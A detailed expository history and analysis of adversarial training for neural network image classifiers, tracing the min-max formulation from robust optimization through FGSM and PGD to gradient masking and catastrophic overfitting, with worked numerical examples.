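The dual-norm formula is less useful when there are more than two classes. A linear classifier for ten digits computes a score for each digit and picks the digit with the highest. Applying the formula to the difference between the correct digit's score and each of the other nine determines exactly whether an attacker can cause an error. But cross-entropy combines all ten scores, and the perturbation that most raises one wrong digit's score relative to the correct digit's may lower another's. As with convex quadratic constraints, the worst perturbation lies at a corner of the box, but no simple rule identifies which one.

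A hidden layer adds another difficulty. In a common type of network, each hidden unit computes max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network is linear as long as the same units have positive u, but a perturbation can change which units those are, and so change the gradient.

The gradient at the original input can lead an attacker to perturb a nonlinear network's input in the wrong direction. For example, a network with one input might have the score 0.5 + x − 6 max(0, x − 0.1), where a positive score is the correct answer. At x = 0 the score is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so for a limit of ε = 0.3 the dual-norm formula predicts that the worst perturbation is −0.3. The classifier appears safe because that perturbation leaves a score of 0.2, but a perturbation of +0.3 switches on the hidden unit and gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.4, which is an error.

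In this example, checking both ends of the interval is enough to find the error. A network with h hidden units of this type can have up to 2^h combinations of active and inactive units within the perturbation set, depending on its inputs and weights. The dual-norm formula can be exact within a region where the combination stays fixed only if the worst perturbation it selects lies in that region.

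Even if the inner problem were solved exactly, the outer problem would still be difficult for a deep network. The network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, which makes its loss nonconvex in the parameters even without an attacker. The guarantees for the convex programs of the 2000s therefore don't carry over to deep networks.

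## How the min-max formulation reached neural networks, 2013 to 2017

By 2008 researchers had written the min-max objective for linear classifiers and trained on it, in one case with a single gradient step per example. Nobody seems to have written it explicitly for neural networks until 2015. The deep-learning work that led to it began with the question of why accurate networks fail on certain images, and took up robust optimization only later.

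### From an attack to a training method

Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* in December 2013. The objective they wrote down describes an attack. In the account by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, the attacker looks for a change Δ to an image x that minimizes

c‖Δ‖₂ + L(θ, x + Δ, y′)

while every pixel of the altered image stays between 0 and 1. Here y′ is a wrong label that the attacker wants the network to give, and c sets the price of a larger change. The search therefore looks for a short perturbation that causes a particular mistake. The inner maximization does something else: it fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the largest loss on the correct label. Szegedy's attack is closer to the radius of stability, the distance from an input to the nearest failure.

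Szegedy's group also put the altered images back into the training data. According to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), this regularized the network somewhat, but every altered image required a computationally intensive constrained optimization, so extensive experiments were impractical. The group's second idea was to penalize how far each layer can stretch a vector. Shaham and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tried it.

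Goodfellow and his co-authors made the attack fast to compute. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, as in the linear digit classifier. If so, one gradient should be enough to find a damaging perturbation, which is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

For logistic regression with two classes, a single step finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted it into the loss and obtained the following training objective:

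average of ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign of the gradient to derive a logistic loss with the penalty ε‖w‖₁. This is the dual-norm formula with the logistic loss, which El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis had covered in their 2003 report. The match doesn't show whether Goodfellow and colleagues knew the older version. Their printed formula multiplies the penalty by y, which gives it the wrong sign for examples labelled −1. They noticed that this penalty can fade, unlike an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁. On MNIST, an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left a network stuck with more than 5% error on its training data, while adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

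For deep networks they used a mixture of two losses, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trains on a weighted sum of two losses, one on the original image and one on a copy perturbed by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The weight on the original image, α, is 0.5 in all the paper's experiments. This differs from the min-max objective in two ways. Half of the weight stays on the unaltered image, which would suit a defender who expects an attack on half of the inputs, and a single FGSM step is used in place of the worst perturbation.

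"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used adversarial training mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. On MNIST, it lowered the error of one network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached an average of 0.782% over five runs. Resistance to attack improved much more. Without adversarial training, a network of this kind misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Two control networks trained this way had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples, in line with the earlier calculation for linear regression.

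Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the procedure can be seen as minimizing the worst-case error under an adversary, or as "learning to play an adversarial game". The min-max idea was therefore present in 2014, stated in words as an interpretation of a method that already worked. They also argued that deep networks were worth training this way because, unlike a linear classifier, a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant near each training image and still separates the classes.

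"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first justifies its perturbation set by the limited precision of digital images. They often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. The ε of 0.007 in the paper's best-known example, an ImageNet photograph, corresponds to the smallest bit. The ε of 0.25 used on MNIST is far above any rounding error. The paper defends this larger value on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

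### The explicit objective in 2015

In their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, Mądry and colleagues credit three 2015 papers with the first explicit min-max formulation for adversarial examples: *Learning with a Strong Adversary* by Ruitong Huang and colleagues, *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* by Chunchuan Lyu and colleagues, and the paper by Shaham and colleagues. According to Mądry's group, all three relied mainly on a linear approximation of the loss and a single step, much like FGSM.

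Huang's and Shaham's papers both appeared in November 2015, and Shaham and colleagues do not cite Huang, so the two groups may well have reached the min-max objective independently. Goodfellow's paper had already described a worst case over a small box around each image, so writing the maximum as a formula was a short step. Shaham and colleagues present their work as an attempt to make Goodfellow's interpretation rigorous.

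They took the tools for this from robust optimization. Their paper explains uncertainty sets, gives a linear program and its robust version, and then proposes this objective for neural networks:

min over θ of the sum over i of [ max over x̃_i in U_i of L(θ, x̃_i, y_i) ]

U_i is the uncertainty set of example i, such as all images within a given distance of x_i. Mądry and colleagues studied the same objective two years later, but with an average instead of the sum.

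The paper by Shaham and colleagues is the best-documented link between robust optimization and adversarial training because of the works it cites. It cites the 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski for the general theory, and the 2011 survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis for the connections between robust optimization and regularization. It also cites the paper by Xu and colleagues on support vector machines and another by the same three authors on regression.

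For their algorithm, Shaham and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor and a 2009 paper by Almir Mutapcic and Stephen Boyd, both on solving a robust problem with little more than a solver for the original problem. Mutapcic and Boyd's method solves the problem for a finite list of possible data, searches for the data on which the current solution does worst, adds them to the list and solves again. Shaham and colleagues call this approach closely related to their own, which differs in part by computing new perturbations at each update and discarding the old ones.

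The link to regularization is weaker than Shaham and colleagues' discussion may suggest. In the lasso result they cite, each column of a data table A holds one feature's values for all the examples, and an opponent may change every column by a vector of Euclidean length at most ρ. For weights x and targets b, the largest error is then ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖₁, because the opponent can change every column in a way that lengthens the error vector in the direction it already points. The limit applies to each feature's changes across the whole data set. In the result they cite on support vector machines, one limit likewise covers the changes to all the examples, whereas the neural network objective limits the changes to each example separately. These equivalences therefore don't prove that the new objective regularizes a network. Shaham and colleagues argued separately and informally that it would, because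 many test images probably lie close to training images of the same class.

They recognised that finding the exact inner maximum is intractable in general, so their algorithm replaces the loss with its linear approximation around x_i. It takes one step to the worst point of that approximation within U_i, then one step in θ. It trains only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on the unaltered ones. Each update needs two forward and backward passes through the network, so they expected training to take twice as long as usual.

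Shaham and colleagues name projected gradient descent (PGD) as a general way to carry out the inner step for sets where the solution has no simple formula. But they propose it for the linear approximation of the loss, whose gradient is the same everywhere. It would therefore never recompute the gradient of the network's actual loss at the altered image, and PGD is stronger than FGSM because it does this.

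They also fitted an older method, the manifold tangent classifier of 2011, into the framework. It assumes that realistic images lie near a curved surface within the space of all possible images, and it penalizes changes in the network's output along that surface. If U_i contains only the points of the surface near x_i, the linear approximation leads to a similar penalty. So the uncertainty set doesn't have to be a norm ball, though nearly everyone who later trained networks this way used one.

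### What the 2015 experiments measured

Shaham and colleagues tested their algorithm on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each collection, they first trained an ordinary network as a baseline. They then altered test images that it classified correctly, using one step under each of the three norms, and stored the 1,203 altered digits and 1,712 altered photographs that it now got wrong. Finally, they trained three more networks with their algorithm, one for each norm.

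| Norm used in training | MNIST test images | Stored MNIST examples | CIFAR-10 test images | Stored CIFAR-10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| Absolute-sum | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| Euclidean | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| Maximum | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The accuracies on the stored examples measure how well the other networks resist attacks made against the baseline. Shaham and colleagues fitted the perturbations to the baseline's parameters and kept only the images that fooled it, so the baseline scores zero. An accuracy of 79.96% means that 962 of the 1,203 attacks failed to fool another network. Robust accuracy in the min-max sense would require perturbations fitted to each network's own parameters. Shaham and colleagues don't say how many stored examples came from each norm, so the ranking of the three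 networks may partly reflect the mix of norms.

A second test was closer to the objective. They attacked each network with FGSM, using the network's own gradients and a range of values of ε, and the three specially trained networks were more robust than the baseline on both collections. This attacker knows θ but takes only one step, of the same kind used in training.

All six specially trained networks were also slightly more accurate than the baseline on unaltered test images. On MNIST, the best of them made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with the baseline's 91. On CIFAR-10, the best made 57 fewer errors than the baseline. Shaham and colleagues give single figures without error margins, so chance may explain part of these gains. Other results from the time were mixed. Shaham and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen on music recordings, in which training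 on adversarial examples did not improve resistance to them.

Under the absolute-sum norm, the best single step changes only one pixel, and for some digits that was enough to make the baseline fail.

### The objections of Mądry and colleagues

One of three differences Mądry and colleagues draw between their work and the papers by Huang and Shaham concerns the inner maximization. They write that the earlier researchers thought it could be hard to solve, whereas their own experiments found that PGD from random starting points often reaches solutions with similar losses. The two positions are compatible, because Shaham and colleagues said that finding the exact maximum is intractable in general, and reaching similar losses repeatedly doesn't prove that PGD found the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

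Their second objection, that the earlier methods train only against one-step attacks, is stronger. A network can learn to withstand the one perturbation that FGSM produces and remain vulnerable to others in the same set. Mądry and colleagues report that networks trained this way were completely vulnerable to slightly more sophisticated multi-step attacks.

The third objection concerns the evaluation. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham's experiments used only FGSM. This is almost right, since the stored examples also included steps under the other two norms, but every attack was a single step. As evidence that such tests mislead, they cite an accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. That figure does not appear in the text or tables of Shaham's paper, so they probably read it from the graph of accuracy against ε on MNIST. They argue that ε = 0.7 allows the earlier grey-image attack, against which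 no classifier can be right more than about a tenth of the time.

FGSM cannot produce that grey image. With ε = 0.7, it moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly 0.7, so a black pixel at 0 ends at −0.7 or 0.7, and a white pixel at 1 ends at 0.3 or 1.7, but neither can end at 0.5. A network can therefore score 70% against this attack while its worst-case accuracy over the same perturbation set is no better than guessing. The objection applies to the measurement and not to the objective that Shaham and colleagues wrote down, because computing the inner maximum exactly would have revealed the low worst-case accuracy.

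The ICLR text keeps the complaint about weak attacks and leaves out the one about the grey image.

### One paper's changing bibliography

Mądry and colleagues changed their paper's references as they revised it several times. The 2017 version cites works by Wald from 1939 and 1945 and a 1992 reprint, Huang's and Shaham's papers, and MohamadAli Torkamani's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It cites nothing on adversarial inputs or robust classifiers from before 2013. The ICLR text adds Lyu's paper and *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues. The September 2019 revision adds Globerson and Roweis's 2006 paper on deleted features, a 2013 paper on attacks by Battista Biggio and colleagues, and a 2018 survey by Biggio and Fabio Roli.

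| Version | Wald | Min-max papers of 2015 | Other work on adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1939, 1945, reprint of 1992 | Huang, Shaham | Torkamani |
| ICLR 2018 | 1939, 1945, reprint of 1992 | Huang, Shaham, Lyu | Torkamani, Dalvi |
| September 2019 | 1945 | Huang, Shaham | Dalvi, Globerson and Roweis, Biggio (2013), Biggio and Roli |

(The last column leaves out work on deep networks, which all three versions cite at length.)

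All three versions refer readers to the 2009 textbook for an overview of robust optimization. None cites the 2003 report on interval data, the work of Trafalis and his co-authors, Dekel and Shamir's paper or the one by Xu and colleagues on support vector machines. These papers had already developed the objective for linear models. The 2019 revision does state that the study of adversarial machine learning is older than the widespread use of deep networks, citing Dalvi's paper and the one by Globerson and Roweis as evidence.

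### Whether the field began in 2004

In their survey *Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin in 2014 with the deep-learning papers on adversarial examples. They put the start a decade earlier, in work on spam filters. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for changing a message. Biggio's 2013 paper, which came out before Szegedy's, used gradients to find altered inputs that evade a trained classifier.

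The older work, however, concerned other models and other threats. Spammers change words and malware writers change files, but these changes don't have to be invisible. The deletions that Globerson and Roweis computed were also visible. In 2013, researchers were surprised that networks with excellent test accuracy failed on images that looked unchanged, and that networks with different designs and training data often misclassified the same altered image. The older training methods also relied on convexity, which deep networks lack.

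The reply is more convincing about training methods than about attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves insisted that linear classifiers have the same flaw, and they criticised treating it as specific to deep networks. If near-linear behaviour is the cause, then researchers who attacked linear classifiers were studying the same phenomenon. Biggio's attack also worked on any classifier with a usable gradient, including neural networks.

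The disagreement is partly about what is being dated. Biggio and Roli's date of 2004 is reasonable for the study of classifiers that face an adaptive opponent. The 2003 report on interval data already had the complete objective for linear models, but it dealt with uncertain measurements. For neural networks, the earliest explicit statements that Mądry and colleagues could name are in three papers from 2015. They claim priority for these papers only "in the context of adversarial examples", a necessary qualification because Globerson and Roweis had trained classifiers against a worst-case opponent in 2006.

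### Not cited, not known, not used

A missing citation does not show that an author was unaware of a work. Mądry and colleagues explain that they discuss only the most closely related papers because there are so many. They cited Lyu's paper and Torkamani's thesis in the ICLR text and left both out of the 2019 revision, though they obviously still knew of them. They also cut the works by Wald that they cited from three to one.

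Mądry and colleagues could have found the older robust classifiers by several routes, but no document shows whether they had done so before 2018. Torkamani's thesis, judging by its title, is about large-margin methods in adversarial settings, which would make it a natural place to find that literature. But they mention it in a list of works on deep networks, which suggests that they did not cite it for its history. Shaham's paper would have led them to Xu and colleagues' paper, which discusses the earlier classifiers. El Ghaoui co-wrote both the textbook they cite and the 2003 report.

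Mądry and colleagues trace their attack to FGSM and to the multi-step version in a 2016 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They justify the parameter update with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory. The training procedure doesn't depend on a dual-norm formula, a robust counterpart or a theorem by Wald, so they could have written the same algorithm without reading any of the 2000s papers on robust classifiers.

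Robust optimization contributed the min-max form of the problem. By separating the inner maximization from the outer minimization, Mądry and colleagues could treat every attack as an attempt to solve the first and every form of adversarial training as an attempt to solve the second, and could assess how well each did. Shaham and colleagues had made the same separation in 2015, citing the robust optimization textbook, and had shown that Goodfellow's FGSM step solves a linearized version of the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues cite their paper as earlier work on the same problem but don't say whether they took the formulation from it.

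## Solving the inner problem with gradient steps

Most attacks on neural networks search for the worst perturbation by following the gradient of the loss. There is no exact formula for that perturbation, so the robustness that training produces depends on how well the search finds it.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, then for a small perturbation δ:

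L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_nδ_n

Under the maximum norm, the best perturbation for this approximation follows the signs of g, as it follows the signs of the weights in a linear model:

δ = ε sign(g)

The formula needs one backward pass through the network, which is why *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls it the "fast" method. Optimization researchers had used linear approximations in this way for decades. In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published an algorithm that repeatedly maximizes or minimizes a linear approximation of the objective over the allowed set and moves part of the way towards the solution. FGSM is the first step of that algorithm when the step goes all the way to the solution.

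For logistic regression, the step solves the inner problem exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a logistic regression model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, how close the step comes to the maximum loss depends on how much the gradient changes between x and x + δ. The gradient can change a lot, because a perturbation that is small in every pixel can still have a large Euclidean length. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.3, that length is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 28.

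Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared single-step and multi-step attacks on ImageNet. FGSM, which takes a single step, made an ordinary network misclassify between 63% and 69% of the images. An attack that took many small steps towards the label the network considered least likely succeeded more than 99% of the time.

### Several steps: projected gradient descent

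PGD computes a new gradient after every step. It starts from a random δ⁰ in the perturbation set S and repeats the following update, where α is the step size:

δᵗ⁺¹ = Π( δᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π returns a point outside S to the nearest point in S. With the Euclidean norm, this shrinks the whole vector to length ε instead of clipping each pixel separately. Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient so that a pixel moves by α whether the gradient is large or tiny, which makes the step size easier to choose.

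The formula in their 2017 paper takes the gradient at x instead of x + δᵗ. This must be a mistake, because the gradient's signs would then be the same at every step and the search would move toward the FGSM solution. The earlier formula by Kurakin and colleagues takes the gradient at the current altered image.

An image with two pixels is enough to show why the new gradients matter. Suppose the limit is ε = 0.3 and the loss at a perturbation (u, v) is:

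2 + 2u + v − 10uv

The gradient is (2 − 10v, 1 − 10u), which equals (2, 1) at the unaltered image. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.3). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.9 there, but the true loss is 2 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 2.0, the same as before the attack.

PGD with a step size of 0.1 and a random start at (0.06, 0.02) takes a different path:

| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection | Loss |
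|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.8, 0.4) | (0.16, 0.12) | (0.16, 0.12) | 2.25 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.26, 0.02) | (0.26, 0.02) | 2.49 |
| 3 | (1.8, −1.6) | (0.36, −0.08) | (0.30, −0.08) | 2.76 |
| 4 | (2.8, −2.0) | (0.40, −0.18) | (0.30, −0.18) | 2.96 |
| 5 | (3.8, −2.0) | (0.40, −0.28) | (0.30, −0.28) | 3.16 |
| 6 | (4.8, −2.0) | (0.40, −0.38) | (0.30, −0.30) | 3.20 |

The second pixel's gradient changes sign after one step, and the search turns towards the corner (0.3, −0.3). That corner has the highest loss in the box, 3.20.

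PGD does worse when it starts from (−0.20, 0.25). It moves to the corner (−0.3, 0.3), where the loss is only 2.60, and stays there because every small move from that corner lowers the loss. With very small steps, about 35% of random starting points lead to this corner. An attacker can reduce the risk by running PGD from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest loss.

The number of steps also limits how far a pixel can move. Kurakin and colleagues started from the unaltered image and used a rule of thumb to choose enough steps for pixels to just reach the edge of the allowed range. Mądry's 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide. If the starting points are uniformly random, about a third of the pixels therefore cannot reach the limit the gradient points to, even when the gradient's sign never changes.

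### Older searches for the worst case

Allen Goldstein published the method of gradient steps with projection in 1964, and Evgenii Levitin and Boris Polyak followed in 1966. It minimizes a function over a convex set, and for a convex function with suitable steps it approaches the minimum. There is no such guarantee when maximizing a network's loss, as the two-pixel example shows. The method also solves a single optimization problem, without an opponent or an outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as the standard method for large-scale constrained optimization and cite no source for it.

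Robust optimization supplied procedures that alternate between the two players. One of them, which Shaham's group cited in 2015, adds the worst data it finds to a list and solves the problem again. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) calls the routine that searches for those data a "pessimizing oracle". The uncertain data may enter the problem in any way, so the search can be as hard as it is for a neural network.

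Mutapcic and Boyd's method converges to a robust optimum if the search is exact. For an approximate search, they claim only, in the 2008 preprint, that the method seems to work very well in practice, subject to the errors in the search. Much the same is true of PGD training, which also uses an approximate search. The outer step of Mutapcic and Boyd's method doesn't suit a deep network, because it assumes a problem that is convex in the decision and solves that problem from scratch each time the list grows.

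Others in robust optimization were also trying to avoid repeatedly computing full solutions. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) replaces both the full re-optimization and the full worst-case search with gradient-based steps that take little computation. The resulting method looks much like adversarial training, but it is for convex problems.

Dimitris Bertsimas, Omid Nohadani and Kwong Meng Teo dropped the assumption of convexity in their 2010 journal article *Robust Nonconvex Optimization for Simulation-based Problems*. They consider engineering designs whose cost comes from a computer simulation. A manufacturer never builds a design exactly as specified, so the cost of nearby designs matters. Their algorithm looks for high-cost neighbours by gradient ascent from several starting points. It then moves the design in a direction that leads away from all the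 high-cost neighbours it has found, and searches again.

Of the older methods, this is the closest in spirit to PGD training, because it uses local gradient search for both the inner and outer parts of a nonconvex problem, without guaranteeing that it finds the worst neighbour. In the method's basic form, however, errors affect the design variables being optimized, whereas an attacker on a classifier changes the input and the defender changes the parameters. The method also protects a single design, while adversarial training averages over thousands of images, each with its own perturbation. Teo's *Nonconvex Robust Optimization* (2009) extended the search to uncertain parameters and to constraints, and applied it to a nanophotonic device and to radiation therapy for cancer. Mądry's 2017 paper does not cite this work, and the resemblance may be coincidental.

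Battista Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack differs from adversarial training with PGD mainly because it has no training step. They used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score for a malicious input, and returned the input to the allowed region whenever it moved too far from the original. They tested the attack on support vector machines and neural networks, using malicious PDF files among other data. Their method is PGD used as an attack, except that it has no random start or signed step and can include a term that keeps the altered input close to known harmless examples.

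Kurakin and colleagues had already trained a deep network against a multi-step attack in 2016, on ImageNet, and reported no benefit. The training took a lot of computation, the network didn't become robust, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell significantly. They suspected that robustness would require a much larger model. The 2017 paper's main contribution on this point was therefore evidence that training against a multi-step attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with large enough networks and a random start.

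### What the random restarts found

Such a crude search could stop at a poor local maximum, as it does from some starting points in the two-pixel example. To find out why it should work, Mądry and colleagues took five random images from each of the two data sets and restarted PGD many times from random points around each image. They did this for networks with and without adversarial training. The 2017 version of the paper shows histograms of 200 restarts per image and mentions a check with about 100,000. Later versions show the 100,000 restarts for each image.

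In individual runs, the loss rose steadily and soon levelled off. The final losses for a given image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. But the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. For MNIST with ε = 0.3, the typical distance between two random points is about 6.9 if we ignore the limits on pixel values. So the search found many separate peaks of about the same height.

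The experiment also produced evidence against relying on the gradient at the original image. Some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with that gradient, so the linear approximation would have predicted that they lower the loss. The correlation between the perturbations and the original gradient weakened as the allowed change grew.

Mądry and colleagues compare the clustering to a common belief about training networks, that the many local minima of the training loss have similar values. This analogy doesn't explain the clustering, and no known theorem implied it.

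### The claim about all first-order attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this evidence that first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find much better maxima than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every first-order attack. They argue that if isolated maxima with a much higher loss exist, first-order methods would have trouble finding them. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it.

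The restarts support part of this. If a fraction p of starting points led to a better maximum, the chance of missing it in 100,000 independent restarts would be about exp(−100,000p), which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.00003. So for the images in the experiment, almost certainly no more than about 0.003% of starting points would lead PGD to a better maximum.

In a space with 784 dimensions, many random restarts can still miss a much higher maximum. Suppose PGD reached such a maximum only if 30 particular pixels all started on the correct side of their original values. A random start would satisfy this with probability 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so 100,000 restarts would have roughly one chance in 10,000 of finding it. An attacker who could guess the correct sides for those 30 pixels would find it easily. Restarting PGD many times tests how much its result depends on the starting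 point, but provides much less evidence about what a different algorithm would find.

Five images is also a small sample. Even if a third of all images had outliers, five random images would include none of them about 13% of the time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. Clustered losses also do not show which images an attacker can get misclassified, because a modest increase in the loss is enough to cause an error when an image is close to the decision boundary. On MNIST, the trained network's accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps but 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps, so nearly 400 of the 10,000 test images withstood the shorter attack and failed under the longer one.

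The comparison with cryptography is also loose, because cryptographers limit the attacker's computation, while "first-order" limits only the kind of information the attacker uses. An attacker with unlimited computation could evaluate the gradient on an extremely fine grid and find the maximum of any smooth loss. The conjecture is therefore plausible only if the number of gradient evaluations is limited, and the paper doesn't state a limit.

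It is best read as a claim about the attacks people were likely to try in 2017. Others repeated it without the reservations. For example, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) calls PGD "the strongest first-order attack" and says that training with it automatically protects against the weaker ones.

### Training against a single step

Training against FGSM can give no protection against PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. It classified 90.3% of ordinary test images correctly and 95.1% of images altered by FGSM, but its accuracy against seven steps of PGD was 0.0%. Against the same PGD attack, the network's accuracy was 4.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with PGD training.

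Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar result on ImageNet a year earlier. They trained a network against a one-step attack that moves towards the least likely label. With a limit of 16 levels, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack. When the attack took many small steps instead, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Under the repeated version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the other network, at 23.2% against 25.9%.

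The 95.1% is strange because it is higher than the accuracy on unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues had seen this too and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single signed step is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise the pattern and read the label from it. They found that the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label or took many steps. They also rechecked the MNIST network from Goodfellow's 2014 paper and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

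Mądry and colleagues at first offered another explanation, that label leaking may be a sign that a network is too small, but their figures make this doubtful. After FGSM training, the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.4% on ordinary images and 90.9% on FGSM images, a difference of 3.5 points. The difference was 4.8 points for the other network, which was ten times wider.

The paper's wording on weak attackers also changed. The 2017 version has a paragraph headed "Even weak adversaries benefit robustness", which says that FGSM training helped against multi-step attacks when ε was small and notes in brackets that this did not happen on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. In later versions, the heading says that FGSM adversaries do not increase robustness for large ε, and the text attributes label leaking to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. The results did not change much, but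 a reader of the first version could easily have concluded that FGSM training was good enough.

### Gradient masking

A network that scores 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD still has adversarial examples, but they are hard to find with one gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. The two-pixel example shows how training can cause it. FGSM picks the corner (0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 2.0, so a defender who trains only on that point sees no damage from the attack and has no reason to reduce the loss of 3.2 at (0.3, −0.3). In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues described this failure, in which small bends in the loss near each image make the linear approximation inaccurate and the network learns to produce weak attacks rather than resist strong ones.

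Transferred attacks, in which an attacker computes perturbations on one network and uses them on another, can expose the problem. They should be less effective than attacks that use the target's own gradients, because the attacker knows less. Yet the wide FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 95.1% accuracy against FGSM computed from its own gradients and only 53.7% against FGSM computed on a separate network with ordinary training. The perturbation set was the same in both cases, so it contained damaging perturbations that FGSM missed when it used the network's own gradients.

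Masking can also come from rounding. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 200 higher than the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then proportional to e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in the usual single precision. The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant would have this effect without changing its predictions.

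However, a zero gradient is sometimes genuine rather than a trick. In the first layer of their robust MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues found that training had left only 3 of 32 filters in use, each of which ignored pixels with brightness below some threshold β. A pixel darker than β − ε cannot affect such a filter under any allowed perturbation. The gradient for that pixel is zero because the filter's output really is flat across the whole box. Distinguishing this case from a trick requires evaluating the loss away from the original image.

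In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, usually by building attacks that replaced or avoided the useless gradients. They found no masking in the other two, one of which was PGD training. This is better evidence for Mądry's method than the restart experiment because outside researchers were trying to break the method with attacks designed for that purpose.

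### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

PGD training needs many gradients for each update of the parameters, so researchers kept looking for ways to use fewer. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass can produce gradients for both the parameters and the image, and their method uses both. It processes the same batch several times in a row, updating the parameters and the perturbation together each time. The perturbation gets several steps, but the network changes between them.

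In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter went back to a single gradient step. They started FGSM at a random point in the perturbation set, took a step slightly longer than ε, and projected the result back onto the set. The accuracy of their networks against PGD attacks was close to that of networks trained with PGD, which seemed to contradict the earlier failures of single-step training.

But the method could fail abruptly. Accuracy against PGD would rise for many passes through the data, then drop to almost zero within about one pass. At the same time, accuracy against the one-step attack used in training went up. Wong and his co-authors called this catastrophic overfitting. They tested the network against PGD on a few training images during training and stopped when the accuracy dropped.

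Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found in the same year that a random start postpones the collapse to larger values of ε without removing its cause. They also found that when the network collapsed, the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby stopped pointing in similar directions. The linear approximation had failed, as in the FGSM-trained networks of 2017. They proposed a penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned.

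The collapse is hard to detect from the training loss alone. In the min-max objective, progress means reducing the largest loss. When a single gradient step approximates that maximum, the measured loss can fall either because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become weaker. Telling these apart requires testing the network against an independent, stronger attack.

### Separate objectives for attacker and learner

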